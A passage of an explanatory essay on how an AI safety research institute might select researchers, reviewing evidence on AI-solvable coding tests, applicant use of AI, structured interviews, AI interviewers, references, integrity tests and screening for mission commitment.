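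Anthropic released the old test to the public, and others now use it to measure AI systems. *CORAL* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, includes it as a benchmark and gives about 147,734 cycles for the unimproved program. The best human score in two hours was around 1,790. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to a public leaderboard, lists 1,378 cycles for Claude Opus 4.8 in three hours and 999 for Claude Fable 5 in four. Opus 4.5 had needed many hours to reach 1,363. These are single unofficial runs, and the newer models may have seen published solutions in training. Still, the old test seems very unlikely to be useful for hiring again. There are no public results for the 2026 models on the puzzles.

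TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that Felix Rieseberg, who manages another engineering team at the company, dropped the coding round for his hires in October. He used to find it a weak but real predictor. He now looks through portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, but says he has no settled replacement. A portfolio seems a worse answer to the same problem, because the employer can't tell how long the work took or how much of it a model did.

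### Banning AI, allowing it, or supervising the test

Anthropic has also changed its general rules on applicants' use of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 the company asked applicants not to use AI assistants at any stage, because it wanted to see how they communicated without help. By July, according to a later Fortune (2025) article, it had replaced the ban with rules for each stage, which let applicants polish their own drafts with Claude. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* still tells applicants to do take-home tests and live interviews without Claude unless the company says otherwise.

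A ban on using AI in a take-home test depends on applicants' honesty. The practice-interview company Interviewing.io once told applicants to cheat with ChatGPT and kept this from the interviewers. According to IT Brew's *Aline Lerner on why job coding tests have gotten so onerous* (2024), no interviewer noticed. When the questions came from a well-known online collection, about 70% of the applicants who cheated passed, compared with the usual 53%. Only 23% passed when the questions were written specially. This favoured original questions in 2024, but Hume's experience suggests that originality alone no longer protects a test.

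Suppose six of the institute's 60 applicants ignore the ban and submit a model's answers, which beat every honest one. All three posts then go to people who cheated. A ban therefore selects for dishonesty, in a field where employers rely on researchers to report their results truthfully.

Allowing AI removes this problem and makes the task more like the job. Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, describes its current approach in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*. Applicants use whatever tools they like in the deeper technical sessions, and interviewers look at how they set priorities, explain decisions, and spot risks. One strong candidate didn't finish the task, but spent the first ten minutes planning and noticed a gap in the instructions that most others had missed. Weak candidates skimmed long stretches of generated code and accepted them. 80,000 Hours also describes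 some work test submissions that were barely edited AI answers, from which the employer can't tell what the applicant would add.

Judgment takes longer to grade than a cycle count, and graders agree about it less. Employers also still need new tasks even if they let candidates use AI. Elicit wrote a new take-home challenge, and Opus 4.5 more or less solved it on the first attempt. Elicit still asks candidates to work without AI in some rounds, including a basic coding check.

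Employers can enforce a ban on AI by supervising the test. TechSpot reports an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers in which 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test with the initial application, and about 70% had moved their tests to in-person or monitored sessions to keep AI out. The labour economist Nicole Bachaud sees no general move away from skills tests among technology companies so far, according to Infobae's *Anthropic eliminó las entrevistas de programación porque Claude resuelve mejor las pruebas* (2026). But supervised tests are usually shorter, make some people nervous, and measure unaided work that the job may no longer involve.

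We don't know which of these predicts performance best, and the studies behind the figure of 0.33 can't settle it because they all date from 2005 or earlier. The answer depends partly on what the researchers will spend their time doing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that the company's hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. An employer with similar needs should probably allow AI in the main task and give marks for the choices applicants make. The few finalists can then spend half an hour under supervision explaining and changing what they submitted, which will be easy for someone who understood the work.

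### Written applications as a signal

Most employers read an application letter before giving any test. A letter written for one particular job used to be informative because it took effort, and serious, capable applicants found that effort more worthwhile. With language models, writing one now takes almost no effort.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how language models changed the value of tailored applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short coding jobs. The study used a language model to score how closely each application matched the job posting. Before such models came into wide use, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when typical bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailored applications also predicted who would finish the job successfully. Afterwards,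 employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

To estimate the effect on hiring, they modeled the market as it was before, then removed the information the letters carried. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These two figures depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the letters' loss of predictive power was observed.

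Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million applications on the same website from around April 2023, when it gave some members a button that wrote the letter for them. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, since employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. People who had written poorly tailored letters before gained the most. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site instead, which favours workers who already have one. These records may not help employers much, as Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

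A polished letter explaining why someone cares about an institute's research now takes a minute to write, as it does for a $100 coding job, although research posts are very different and their applicants also have papers and references. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs were finished, so the letters may not have helped employers much even before. A short task is a better use of an applicant's hour than a letter.

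### The cost to applicants

80,000 Hours notes that AI safety organisations usually pay applicants for longer tests. Payment makes it easier for people without savings to apply, but it doesn't give more free time to someone with a full-time job and small children.

Longer tests make some applicants drop out. Suppose that lengthening a test raises its validity from 0.30 to 0.35 but makes half of the 60 applicants drop out, regardless of ability. As with declined offers, halving the pool lowers the mean score of the three hires from about 2.0 to 1.7. Their expected performance is about 0.6 standard deviations above average with either test, so the institute gains nothing from the extra hours. If people with other offers are the first to leave, the hires' expected performance is lower with the longer test.

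Applicants also learn about the job from the test, so some dropouts save the employer from hiring someone who would dislike the work. The 80,000 Hours guide describes how its author gave up a five-hour editing test after an hour, with a headache and a growing sense of dread, and concluded that he hated editing academic writing.

The institute can cut the applicants' total time from 240 hours to 120 by giving everyone a one-hour task and only the best 20 a further three-hour one. But if the one-hour task is a weak screen, keeping only 20 applicants may exclude about half of the best ones. An institute that can't accept that loss should improve the one-hour task before it adds a longer second stage.

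Rejected applicants can still benefit from a test if the employer passes their results on. Many of the organisations that 80,000 Hours works with refer strong runners-up to one another, and the guide's author got a job that way after another organisation turned him down. With the applicant's permission, an institute could include the marked test with the referral, which might spare the applicant another four-hour test.

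## Interviews, references and research proposals

Interviews and references can cover what a short test leaves out. An applicant who has been through a long, difficult project can describe it in an interview, and a former supervisor may have seen the work firsthand. A research proposal can show which questions the applicant thinks are worth answering. This evidence takes little time or money to collect, but it consists of people's accounts and opinions, so its value depends heavily on how the employer asks for it and scores it.

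### How structure changes an interview

In an unstructured interview, each interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and leaves with an overall impression. For a structured interview, the institute lists perhaps five things its researchers must do well, writes one or two questions about each, and asks every candidate the same questions. It also writes sample answers, which psychologists call anchors, that would earn a low, middling or high score. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, but they score each answer against the anchors.

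When interviewers ask candidates different questions, one candidate may do better simply because the conversation was easier. A generous interviewer's 4 may also mean the same as a strict one's 2 if the rating scale has no anchors, which describe the kind of answer that earns each score.

As with work samples, interviewers should write down their scores before they talk to each other. Suppose the director and two colleagues score the candidates independently, and any two sets of scores correlate at 0.5. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the three has a reliability of 0.75. If the two colleagues hear the director's score first and adopt it, the average will be no more reliable than the director's score alone. If each person's independent score has a validity of 0.30, the average of all three would have a validity of about 0.37.

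Questions can ask what the candidate did in the past or what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Here is one of each for a research post, with anchors (scores of 2 and 4 are for answers in between):

| Score | "Tell us about a project you stopped or changed because the results went against it." | "Four months into a project, your main result disappears when you repeat the experiment. Your co-author wants to submit the original result in three weeks. What do you do?" |
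|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can't name one, or carried on until someone else ended it | Submits the original result, or leaves the decision to the co-author |
| 3 | Stopped once the problem was obvious, and can explain what went wrong | Delays the paper and repeats the experiment again |
| 5 | Decided in advance what would count against the idea, checked it early, and saved something useful from the work | Also looks for the cause of the difference, works out how many runs would settle it, and agrees with the co-author now on what to report in each case |

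The question about the past covers months of real behaviour, and a convincing answer is fairly hard to invent if the interviewer asks for details, such as what the first bad result looked like. But a recent graduate may never have had a project worth stopping. The hypothetical question is fairer to newcomers, though a candidate may know what a good researcher would do without doing it in practice. There is some evidence that hypothetical questions predict performance slightly less well in complex jobs. An institute can use both kinds, and give more weight to the question about the past when a candidate has enough experience.

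### Why structured interviews vary so much

Structured interviews have the highest average validity in Sackett and colleagues' table, 0.42, but their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. If validities follow a bell curve, in about one setting in nine a structured interview predicts less well than the average *unstructured* one.

O'Shea and Luscombe, writing for SIOP, the professional society of American work psychologists, note that employers use structured interviews to measure a wide range of qualities. One firm's interview may assess sales experience and another's patience with customers, whereas cognitive tests measure much the same ability everywhere. Interviewers' training and the quality of the questions probably matter too. O'Shea and Luscombe call for research into which factors matter.

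So an institute that writes its own interview shouldn't assume a validity of 0.42. On the earlier assumptions, choosing three hires from 60 applicants by interview alone would be worth about $22,000 per hire per year if the interview's validity were 0.18, and about $52,000 if it were 0.42. That $30,000 difference justifies several days of preparation. The institute could try the questions on its own staff, drop any that everyone answers equally well, and rewrite the anchors wherever two interviewers give the same answer very different scores.

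### Interviews that made predictions worse

In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) tested many employers' assumption that an informal chat can do no harm because they can ignore it if it reveals nothing. Each of 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a particular semester. Before predicting, they saw the student's previous average grade and learned that it was the best statistical predictor. Most also predicted a second student's grade from background information alone.

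Predictions made after an interview correlated at 0.31 with actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. Previous grades alone would have correlated at 0.65. Dana and colleagues think irrelevant details from the conversation diluted the useful information.

Some interviewees secretly gave random answers for the second half of the interview. They looked at the first letters of the last two words in each question, and answered yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. No interview broke down, and the interviewers rated these conversations as no less informative than honest ones. Their predictions were no less accurate either. Later in the research, 57% of 169 students expected an interview with random answers to be more helpful than no interview.

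The harm to predictions was less consistent than people's confidence in the interviews. The predictions of 64 other students correlated with the grades at 0.28 when they had watched a recorded interview and at 0.26 when they had not. Across both experiments combined, predictions were still better without an interview. But the first experiment had only seven semester grades to predict, and the interviewers were untrained students. They also had an unusually good predictor, so they had more accuracy to lose by adding an interview. An institute that has only a CV has less to lose from an informal interview, but one that has already marked two good work samples is in much the same position as the students.

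In 1979, Texas legislators made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. According to Dana and colleagues, by the end of their first year after medical school these students did not differ meaningfully from the others in grades, clinical performance, honours or dropout.

### An experiment with AI interviewers

Interviewers may not follow the interview guide they are given. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters and the AI used the same guide, which had up to 14 topics. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores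 before deciding whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about eight more employees who stayed at least a month. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. The gap was partly because recruiters cut about a quarter of their interviews short when an applicant failed to meet some requirement. The AI did this much less often.

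The higher offer rate doesn't by itself show that the AI interviews led to better choices, because recruiters also gave higher scores to people the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves. The retention figures are better evidence, but among the people who started work, 82% of both groups were still there a month later. The AI's advantage came from more people getting offers and turning up. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. (After the experiment, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm.)

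Whether someone stays a month in a call-centre job is weak evidence of whether they would succeed in research. Jabarian and Henkel also suggest that AI interviewers help most where an employer has many people conducting interviews inconsistently. The firm had 131 recruiters, whereas an institute can have the same two people interview every finalist. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

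Applicants may also be unwilling to do AI interviews. In the Philippine experiment, 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical faults. In *Better Together* (2025), a separate experiment, only 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants completed the 30-to-40-minute AI interview. AI interviews don't necessarily save staff time either. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters in the Philippines took about twice as long to review them. A small research employer would do better to have its own interviewers cover every topic with every candidate.

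### Getting useful answers from references

Schmidt and Hunter estimated in 1998 that reference checks have a validity of only 0.26, about half their figure for structured interviews, even though a former supervisor has seen far more of an applicant's work than any interviewer will.

Incentives explain much of this. Applicants choose their referees and leave out likely critics. The referee often likes the applicant, may benefit if a former student gets a good job, and risks a quarrel or even a lawsuit by being blunt. If referees call 54 of the institute's 60 applicants excellent, their letters might help it reject the other six, but can't help it choose among the 54. Employers then read meaning into small differences in enthusiasm, which is unfair to applicants whose referees come from places where people praise less freely.

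It is harder to be vague in answer to a question that asks for a comparison:

- How many junior researchers have you supervised in the past five years, and where would you rank her among them?
- What could the best of them do that she can't do yet?
- Which ideas in your joint paper were hers?
- What kind of project would you not give her?

A referee who ranks a candidate third out of twelve gives useful information even if they are fond of all twelve. The rank depends on how many people the referee has supervised and how good they were, so the institute should ask about both. A mentor at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, may have a group of fellows to compare. A referee who has supervised only one student can't rank them but can still describe what they did.

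Phone calls have some advantages over letters. The referee doesn't have to put criticism in writing, and the caller can ask for an example when an answer is vague. The institute should ask every referee the same questions and score the answers, as it does in interviews. With the applicant's permission, it should also speak to their most recent supervisor, even if the applicant didn't list them. Two half-hour calls for each of six finalists take six hours, which is less than one day of a paid trial. Asking questions this way should make referees' answers differ more between applicants, which is necessary for a better prediction but doesn't guarantee one.

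### Judging proposals and past work

The best evidence on whether experts can judge proposals comes from research funders. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, panels of scientists score grant applications. The NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is best, and funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out.

Two economists compared these percentiles with the later results of more than 130,000 funded grants. A score 10 points worse went with about 19% fewer highly cited papers and 14% fewer patents, according to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*. When the economists compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year, a score 10 points worse went with about 20% fewer citations. Taking account of applicants' earlier publications reduced this only to 15%, so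 most of the link between scores and citations came from something reviewers saw in the applications that a publication list doesn't show.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the correlation between scores and citations was only about 0.09. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Even among grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications and let a lottery decide among them.

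The two analyses are compatible, because a real difference in averages can be almost useless for predicting how a single grant will do. Citations are spread very unequally across grants, with a median of 116 and a mean of 291.

Both analyses also leave out rejected applications. This is reasonable, since unfunded projects would look worse for lack of money even if they had been equally promising. But it causes the same range restriction as studying only the people an employer hired. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top fifth cuts their standard deviation to about 0.47 of its original size, and a correlation of 0.09 within that group would correspond to about 0.19 among all applicants. The lognormal model would raise this to nearly 0.3 for the logarithm of citations, about as high as the revised validity of a cognitive test. These estimates assume that reviewers judge weak applications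 as accurately as strong ones, which the data on funded grants can't confirm.

Exceptions to the funding rule also distort the results. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, worse scores were associated with more citations. NIH officials presumably saw other strengths in these proposals, much as a graduate department admits students with poor test scores only if their letters are excellent.

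Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better received more citations than the rest, but scores between 3 and 20 predicted very little. This suggests that the institute should use proposals to draw up a shortlist and to spot an outstanding proposal, but not to choose between finalists whose marks differ only slightly. If finalists are that close, it can gather a different kind of evidence, such as a second work sample, instead of holding a lottery.

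NIH applicants are mostly established scientists, and for most of the period their applications ran to 25 pages. A junior applicant's two-page proposal contains much less, and a language model may have written it. The institute should therefore have finalists defend their proposals in the interview and ask them what they would do in the first week, which existing paper is closest to their proposal, and what result would make them give up.

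The same approach works for past papers. An interviewer can read one the candidate has chosen, rather than counting them, and ask which decisions the candidate made and what they would now do differently. A referee who worked on the paper can then confirm who did what.

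## Screening for integrity, motivation and commitment to the mission

An applicant who does well on every task and interview may still invent data, lose interest in a hard project after three months, or leave as soon as another employer offers more money. Employers would learn more about these risks by assessing honesty, drive and agreement with the organisation's aims separately, because these traits predict different things. Many instead try to rule out all three problems by asking why the applicant wants the job.

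Honesty affects the risk of misconduct, which in research includes making up results, hiding failed runs and leaking confidential work. Drive affects how hard someone works when a project is going badly and nobody is watching. Agreement with the mission matters most when researchers are free to choose, such as when they pick a problem to work on or decide whether to stay after a company offers twice the salary. People can easily have one of these traits without the others. A researcher who is very worried about AI may be careless with data, and an honest, hard-working one may not care whether her results make AI safer or just more powerful.

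### Integrity tests

An *integrity test* is a questionnaire meant to predict dishonest or disruptive behaviour at work. Most of the evidence comes from shops and other service businesses. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, distinguish overt tests from personality-based ones. Overt tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as how many employees steal, whether a firm should sack someone for taking home a box of pens, and what the applicant has stolen. Personality-based tests disguise their purpose with questions about traits such as dependability and sociability, and are meant to predict a wider range of trouble, including absence, drug use and violence. Ones and colleagues suspect that both kinds mainly measure conscientiousness, the trait of being careful, dependable and responsible.

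They pooled 665 correlations and published the results a year later as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Their best estimate of validity for supervisors' ratings was 0.41, from studies that tested applicants and followed the people hired. That would make a cheap questionnaire about as accurate as a structured interview. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, were stricter about which studies to include. Their averages across all designs were much lower:

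| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct, self-reported | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct, from records or other people | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.15 |

(Ones and colleagues corrected for range restriction as well as unreliable measures of behaviour. Doing the same for the 0.15 raises it only to 0.18.)

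In both analyses, the tests predict admitted misconduct far better than misconduct that someone else noticed, partly because employers don't catch most thieves. But someone who admits on a test to having stolen will probably admit it again on a second questionnaire, and the employer learns little from the second admission.

### The dispute over test publishers' data

Much of the evidence on integrity tests comes from companies that sell them. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average validity for job performance of 0.27 in publishers' studies and 0.12 in other studies. In the older analysis by Ones and colleagues, only 247 of the 665 correlations came from published studies or reviews. Most of the rest came from the tests' publishers and authors, sometimes as computer printouts that nobody had written up. Ones and colleagues found almost no difference between published and unpublished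 results, but that doesn't rule out bias in the publishers' studies, which can also appear in journals.

In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), Ones and colleagues objected that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that weren't integrity tests. They also argued that the publisher gap doesn't prove bias, because the two groups' studies may differ in other ways. The publishers responded in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012), where they welcomed the link with misconduct and attributed the analysis's more cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Van Iddekinge and colleagues answered that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the excluded studies gave implausible results, with corrected validities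 as high as 0.80 where the outcome was a lie-detector test.

In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) tried to find out why the two analyses disagree but couldn't. They thought neither the exclusions nor the statistical corrections were likely to explain the gap, and neither team had documented all its data well enough to trace the cause.

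An employer who can't inspect the data should probably start from the lower figures, since the higher ones depend more on people who sell the tests. Integrity scores are almost unrelated to cognitive ability. If they are also unrelated to work-sample scores, adding an integrity test to a work sample with a validity of 0.33 would raise the validity to 0.36 on the lower estimate and 0.53 on the higher. The institute would gain about $4,000 per hire per year in the first case and $24,000 in the second. Even $4,000 would be a good return on a short questionnaire, and Ones and colleagues cite studies that found no gap in average scores between white and minority applicants. But only 11 of their 222 correlations with job performance came from complex jobs, covering 754 people, and nobody seems to have checked whether these tests predict scientific fraud.

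### Faking, conscientiousness and interests

Applicants can usually tell which answer an employer would like. Ones and colleagues think that faking does little harm, because integrity tests predicted supervisors' ratings at least as well among applicants (0.42) as among current staff (0.33), who have less to gain by lying. Their other results are less reassuring. When people took an overt test and reported their own misconduct at about the same time, the two correlated at 0.99 among employees and 0.46 among applicants. Ones and colleagues attribute the gap to applicants shading their answers. (A correlation of 0.99 between two questionnaires is hard to believe, and suggests either that they asked nearly the same thing or that the corrections went too far.)

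As with a leaked work sample, inflated scores distort the top of the list most. Suppose a fifth of applicants exaggerate enough to raise their scores by one standard deviation, and that they are no more or less honest at work than the others. Exaggerators will then make up about 64% of the top-scoring 5%. Rejecting only the lowest-scoring tenth would still favor them, because that cutoff would remove 12% of the candid applicants and under 2% of the exaggerators. If people who exaggerate on tests also exaggerate in papers, screening this way would increase the share of hires who do so.

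Questionnaires on conscientiousness and interests have the same weakness. Sackett and colleagues' 2022 revision estimates a validity of 0.19 for conscientiousness measures and 0.24 for interest measures. Interests seem promising for research, since people who enjoy reading logs and chasing odd results will do more of it. But an institute can ask about interests more directly, for example by asking candidates to describe something they investigated without being told to.

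### When serious misconduct is rare

Suppose 2% of applicants would commit serious misconduct if hired, and a test flags 70% of them and 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, the test flags 14 of the 20 who would commit misconduct and 98 of the 980 who wouldn't. So only 14 of the 112 people it flags, or one in eight, would commit misconduct.

No integrity test is likely to catch 70% of the true cases while flagging only 11% of applicants. If test scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow bell curves, that would require a correlation of about 0.67 between them. With Van Iddekinge and colleagues' correlation of 0.32, a test that flagged the same number of people would catch about a third of the true cases, and only one in 17 flagged applicants would be a true case.

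Ones and colleagues reply that this objection assumes the employer would otherwise hire everybody. The institute will turn away 57 of its 60 applicants whatever it does, and any valid test reduces the number of good people among those it rejects. They are right about the employer's interests. Rejecting everyone the test flags lowers the average score of the institute's hires from about 2.06 to 2.01, which costs only about $900 per hire per year if its other methods have a validity of 0.3. But the benefit is also small. The better of the two tests would prevent one serious case per 75 hires, and the more realistic one about one per 210. If people stay three years, the realistic test is worth using only if a serious case costs at least nearly $600,000.

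The reply also doesn't help applicants who are wrongly labelled dishonest. Ranking eleventh for a job does no lasting harm, but a reputation for dishonesty could, especially in a small field where employers refer runners-up to one another. An integrity score should therefore never leave the hiring file. Having a colleague rerun every important result would protect most institutes better, and it catches honest mistakes as well as invented data.

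### Does better pay attract less committed people?

Employers with a mission often worry that high salaries will attract people who only want the money. Economists have tested this in public services by randomly varying what recruiters advertised.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government recruitment drive that announced different salaries at different sites. Applicants sat exams that measured their reasoning, personality and motivation. Dal Bó and colleagues found that higher pay attracted more able applicants who were no less drawn to public service, and that it made people more likely to accept an offer. They estimated that a 10% rise in pay increased the supply of willing workers by about 20%. The experiment is strong evidence about who applies, but not about how well recruits later did the work.

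*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed recruits into the job in Zambia, where the government was hiring health workers for remote villages across 48 districts. In half the districts, recruitment posters used the phrase "boost your career" and mentioned promotion to nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, they read "Want to serve your community?" Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences between the two groups should reflect who had applied rather than what the posters had promised.

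Applicants in the career districts were, on average, more able but less concerned with helping others. The most able applicants there, however, cared about helping others as much as the most able applicants in the other districts, and the panels hired mostly for ability. The career recruits made 29% more household visits, held twice as many community meetings and were no more likely to quit. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

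*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found the opposite in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting women to visit households, give health checks and sell products such as soap for a small profit. Earnings varied widely, and each recruitment leaflet gave one of three monthly figures from that range: up to 200,000 shillings (about $59), up to 30,000 ($9) or at least 7,000 ($2). A summary by the research network J-PAL, *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, reports about three applicants per vacancy with the highest figure and two with the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health were *less* likely to apply when the leaflet gave the highest figure. Recruits who had seen that figure did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and after two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit.

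Disappointment may account for some of the quitting, since many of those women must have earned far less than the leaflet suggested. Ashraf and colleagues interpret the quitting that way, and in their own experiment the surprise was an extra benefit. Still, people who know little about a job also use the pay to judge what sort of job it is. In a second group of women, who only read the leaflets and answered questions, about 40% of those who saw the lowest figure thought earning money came before improving health, and the highest figure raised this share by 7 percentage points.

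The other big difference is how much choice the recruiters had. Ashraf and colleagues show why this matters with a simple model in which people apply only if the job beats their best alternative. Suppose the institute pays $150,000, and the most committed people would give up $250,000 a year to do its work. Its most able applicant will be someone who could earn $400,000 elsewhere. If the institute raises its pay to $250,000, its most able applicant will be someone who could earn $500,000. In both cases, that person must be among the most committed. But the higher salary also attracts people who could earn $300,000 and care only a little about the work. An employer who can recognise the most able applicants can use the higher salary to hire more able people who are just as committed. One that picks almost at random from two or three applicants, as BRAC had to, ends up with more of the people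 who care less.

A research institute is somewhere in between. It has many applicants per post, but with a validity of 0.3 it often hires someone who isn't among the ablest, so it can't count on the Zambian result. Nor is low pay a good way to test commitment. It turns away the ablest people first, along with anyone who has children to support. (A more recent experiment with farm advisers in Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues' *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, found "no good news" on improving services through recruitment.)

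### How AI safety employers test commitment

Anthropic's founders say they started the company to make AI safe, and working there can now make people rich. All its candidates have a "culture interview" with an employee nominated by colleagues, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Interviewers asked one candidate how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. They also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. The questions are only suggestions, and two former employees said the stock question was new since their time. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

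Bloomberg Businessweek has also described the interview. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, it covers candidates' values and worldview, and the company expects them to think critically about Anthropic itself. In a Bloomberg broadcast on the subject, a journalist said that the company wants people to push back, but also has a very definite idea of its culture and looks for people who will fit it. These aims conflict when a candidate pushes back on the culture.

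The stock question has the same flaw as an overt integrity test, because everyone can see the right answer. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly said they would not be happy and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. This is one person's account, but if interviewers do mark down such answers, candidates benefit from saying what Anthropic wants to hear. Axios reports that some candidates now pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

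As in other interviews, answers about the past are harder to invent. An interviewer could ask when the candidate last gave something up for a cause, how that affected them, and who else would remember it. Interviewers have to allow for circumstances when they score the answer, since someone supporting a parent can't afford the year of unpaid research that someone with savings can. To learn how a candidate would choose problems, the institute could describe two projects, one likely to produce a well-cited paper and the other more useful, and ask how the candidate would decide.

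An institute can also test whether people *understand* the mission. It might give finalists half an hour, without the internet or AI tools, to explain why a system trained by reward might come to seek power, and then to give the best argument that it won't. A sceptic can score full marks. Applicants can study for the test, but they will at least learn something about the subject by doing so.

### The argument over commitment among fellows

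People in AI safety disagree about whether the field's training fellowships have started to admit capable people who don't much care about its aims. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in the summer of 2022 and about 4% three years later. They agree that the fellowships' technical standard has risen.

Critics say the fellowships have also become something to put on a CV. A famous programme that can lead to a highly paid job at an AI company will attract people who want the job, and scoring applicants on coding and machine-learning experience won't distinguish these people from the rest. Some critics claim that many fellows finish without being able to explain why advanced AI might threaten humanity. They fear that these fellows will go on to make AI more powerful, or do whatever safety research is easiest to publish. On this view, choosing who gets in is a programme's best chance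 to influence what fellows do later, because it has no control over them after they leave.

Defenders reply that senior researchers already have more good ideas than time, and need people who can run difficult experiments. Many mentors ask for such people, and think fellows can learn strategy and judgment on the job. Defenders add that someone who doesn't fear catastrophe may still build a useful research tool, and do it well, out of curiosity or pride in their work. Critics answer that people can satisfy their curiosity and pride at least as easily by building more powerful AI.

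Both sides could be right about different jobs. A shared mission matters less for an engineer who builds what a trusted colleague asks for than for someone who will choose their own projects or lead a team. The average quality of fellows may also matter less than the number of exceptional ones, if research output is as unequal as paper counts suggest. A programme that chose people for their fascination with an obscure subject might have had weaker fellows on average and still produced more of the field's leaders. This is speculation, but rising average scores don't rule it out.

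A programme with 25 applicants per place can select for both skill and commitment without losing much expected performance. Suppose it considers only the half of its applicants who show real commitment, and that commitment is unrelated to skill. It must then take the top 8% of that half instead of the top 4% of everyone, and the average skill score of its fellows falls from about 2.15 to 1.86. If the score has a validity of 0.4, their expected performance falls by about 0.12 standard deviations. A modest increase in the share who stay in the field could make up for that, provided the programme can recognise commitment.

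### What a commitment test costs

The same filter would halve the institute's pool. As with declined offers, a smaller pool means weaker hires, which at a validity of 0.3 costs the institute about $5,400 per hire per year, whether or not the filter works. If applicants can pass the filter by rehearsing, the institute will have lost good researchers and hired fluent speakers instead.

Screening for commitment to the mission can lead to conformity, and the harm from that is harder to measure. Suppose an institute believes that one line of research will make AI safe, and hires only people who agree. If the idea is wrong, nobody on the staff is likely to notice early, and interviewers who share the mistake will choose the new hires. Candidates will learn to hide their doubts, which is a bad habit in a researcher. The institute can avoid some of this by asking candidates to agree on the aim, such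 as preventing harm from AI, and counting well-reasoned disagreement about how to achieve it in their favour.

Friends of the current staff also have an advantage, because they know the vocabulary and the expected opinions. A physicist from another country may care just as much about the mission but use words that sound wrong to the interviewer. Written scoring anchors help here, as they do in any structured interview. For example, a score of 5 might require candidates to describe a choice that involved a sacrifice and explain clearly why they made it, while naming the right authors would earn no points.

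## Paid trials before a permanent offer

In a *paid trial*, a finalist does days or weeks of real or realistic work before the employer decides whether to make a permanent offer. Faking commitment through a week of work is much harder than rehearsing an interview answer about it. A trial costs far more per person than a test or an interview, so it makes sense only for the last few candidates.

### What a week of work can reveal

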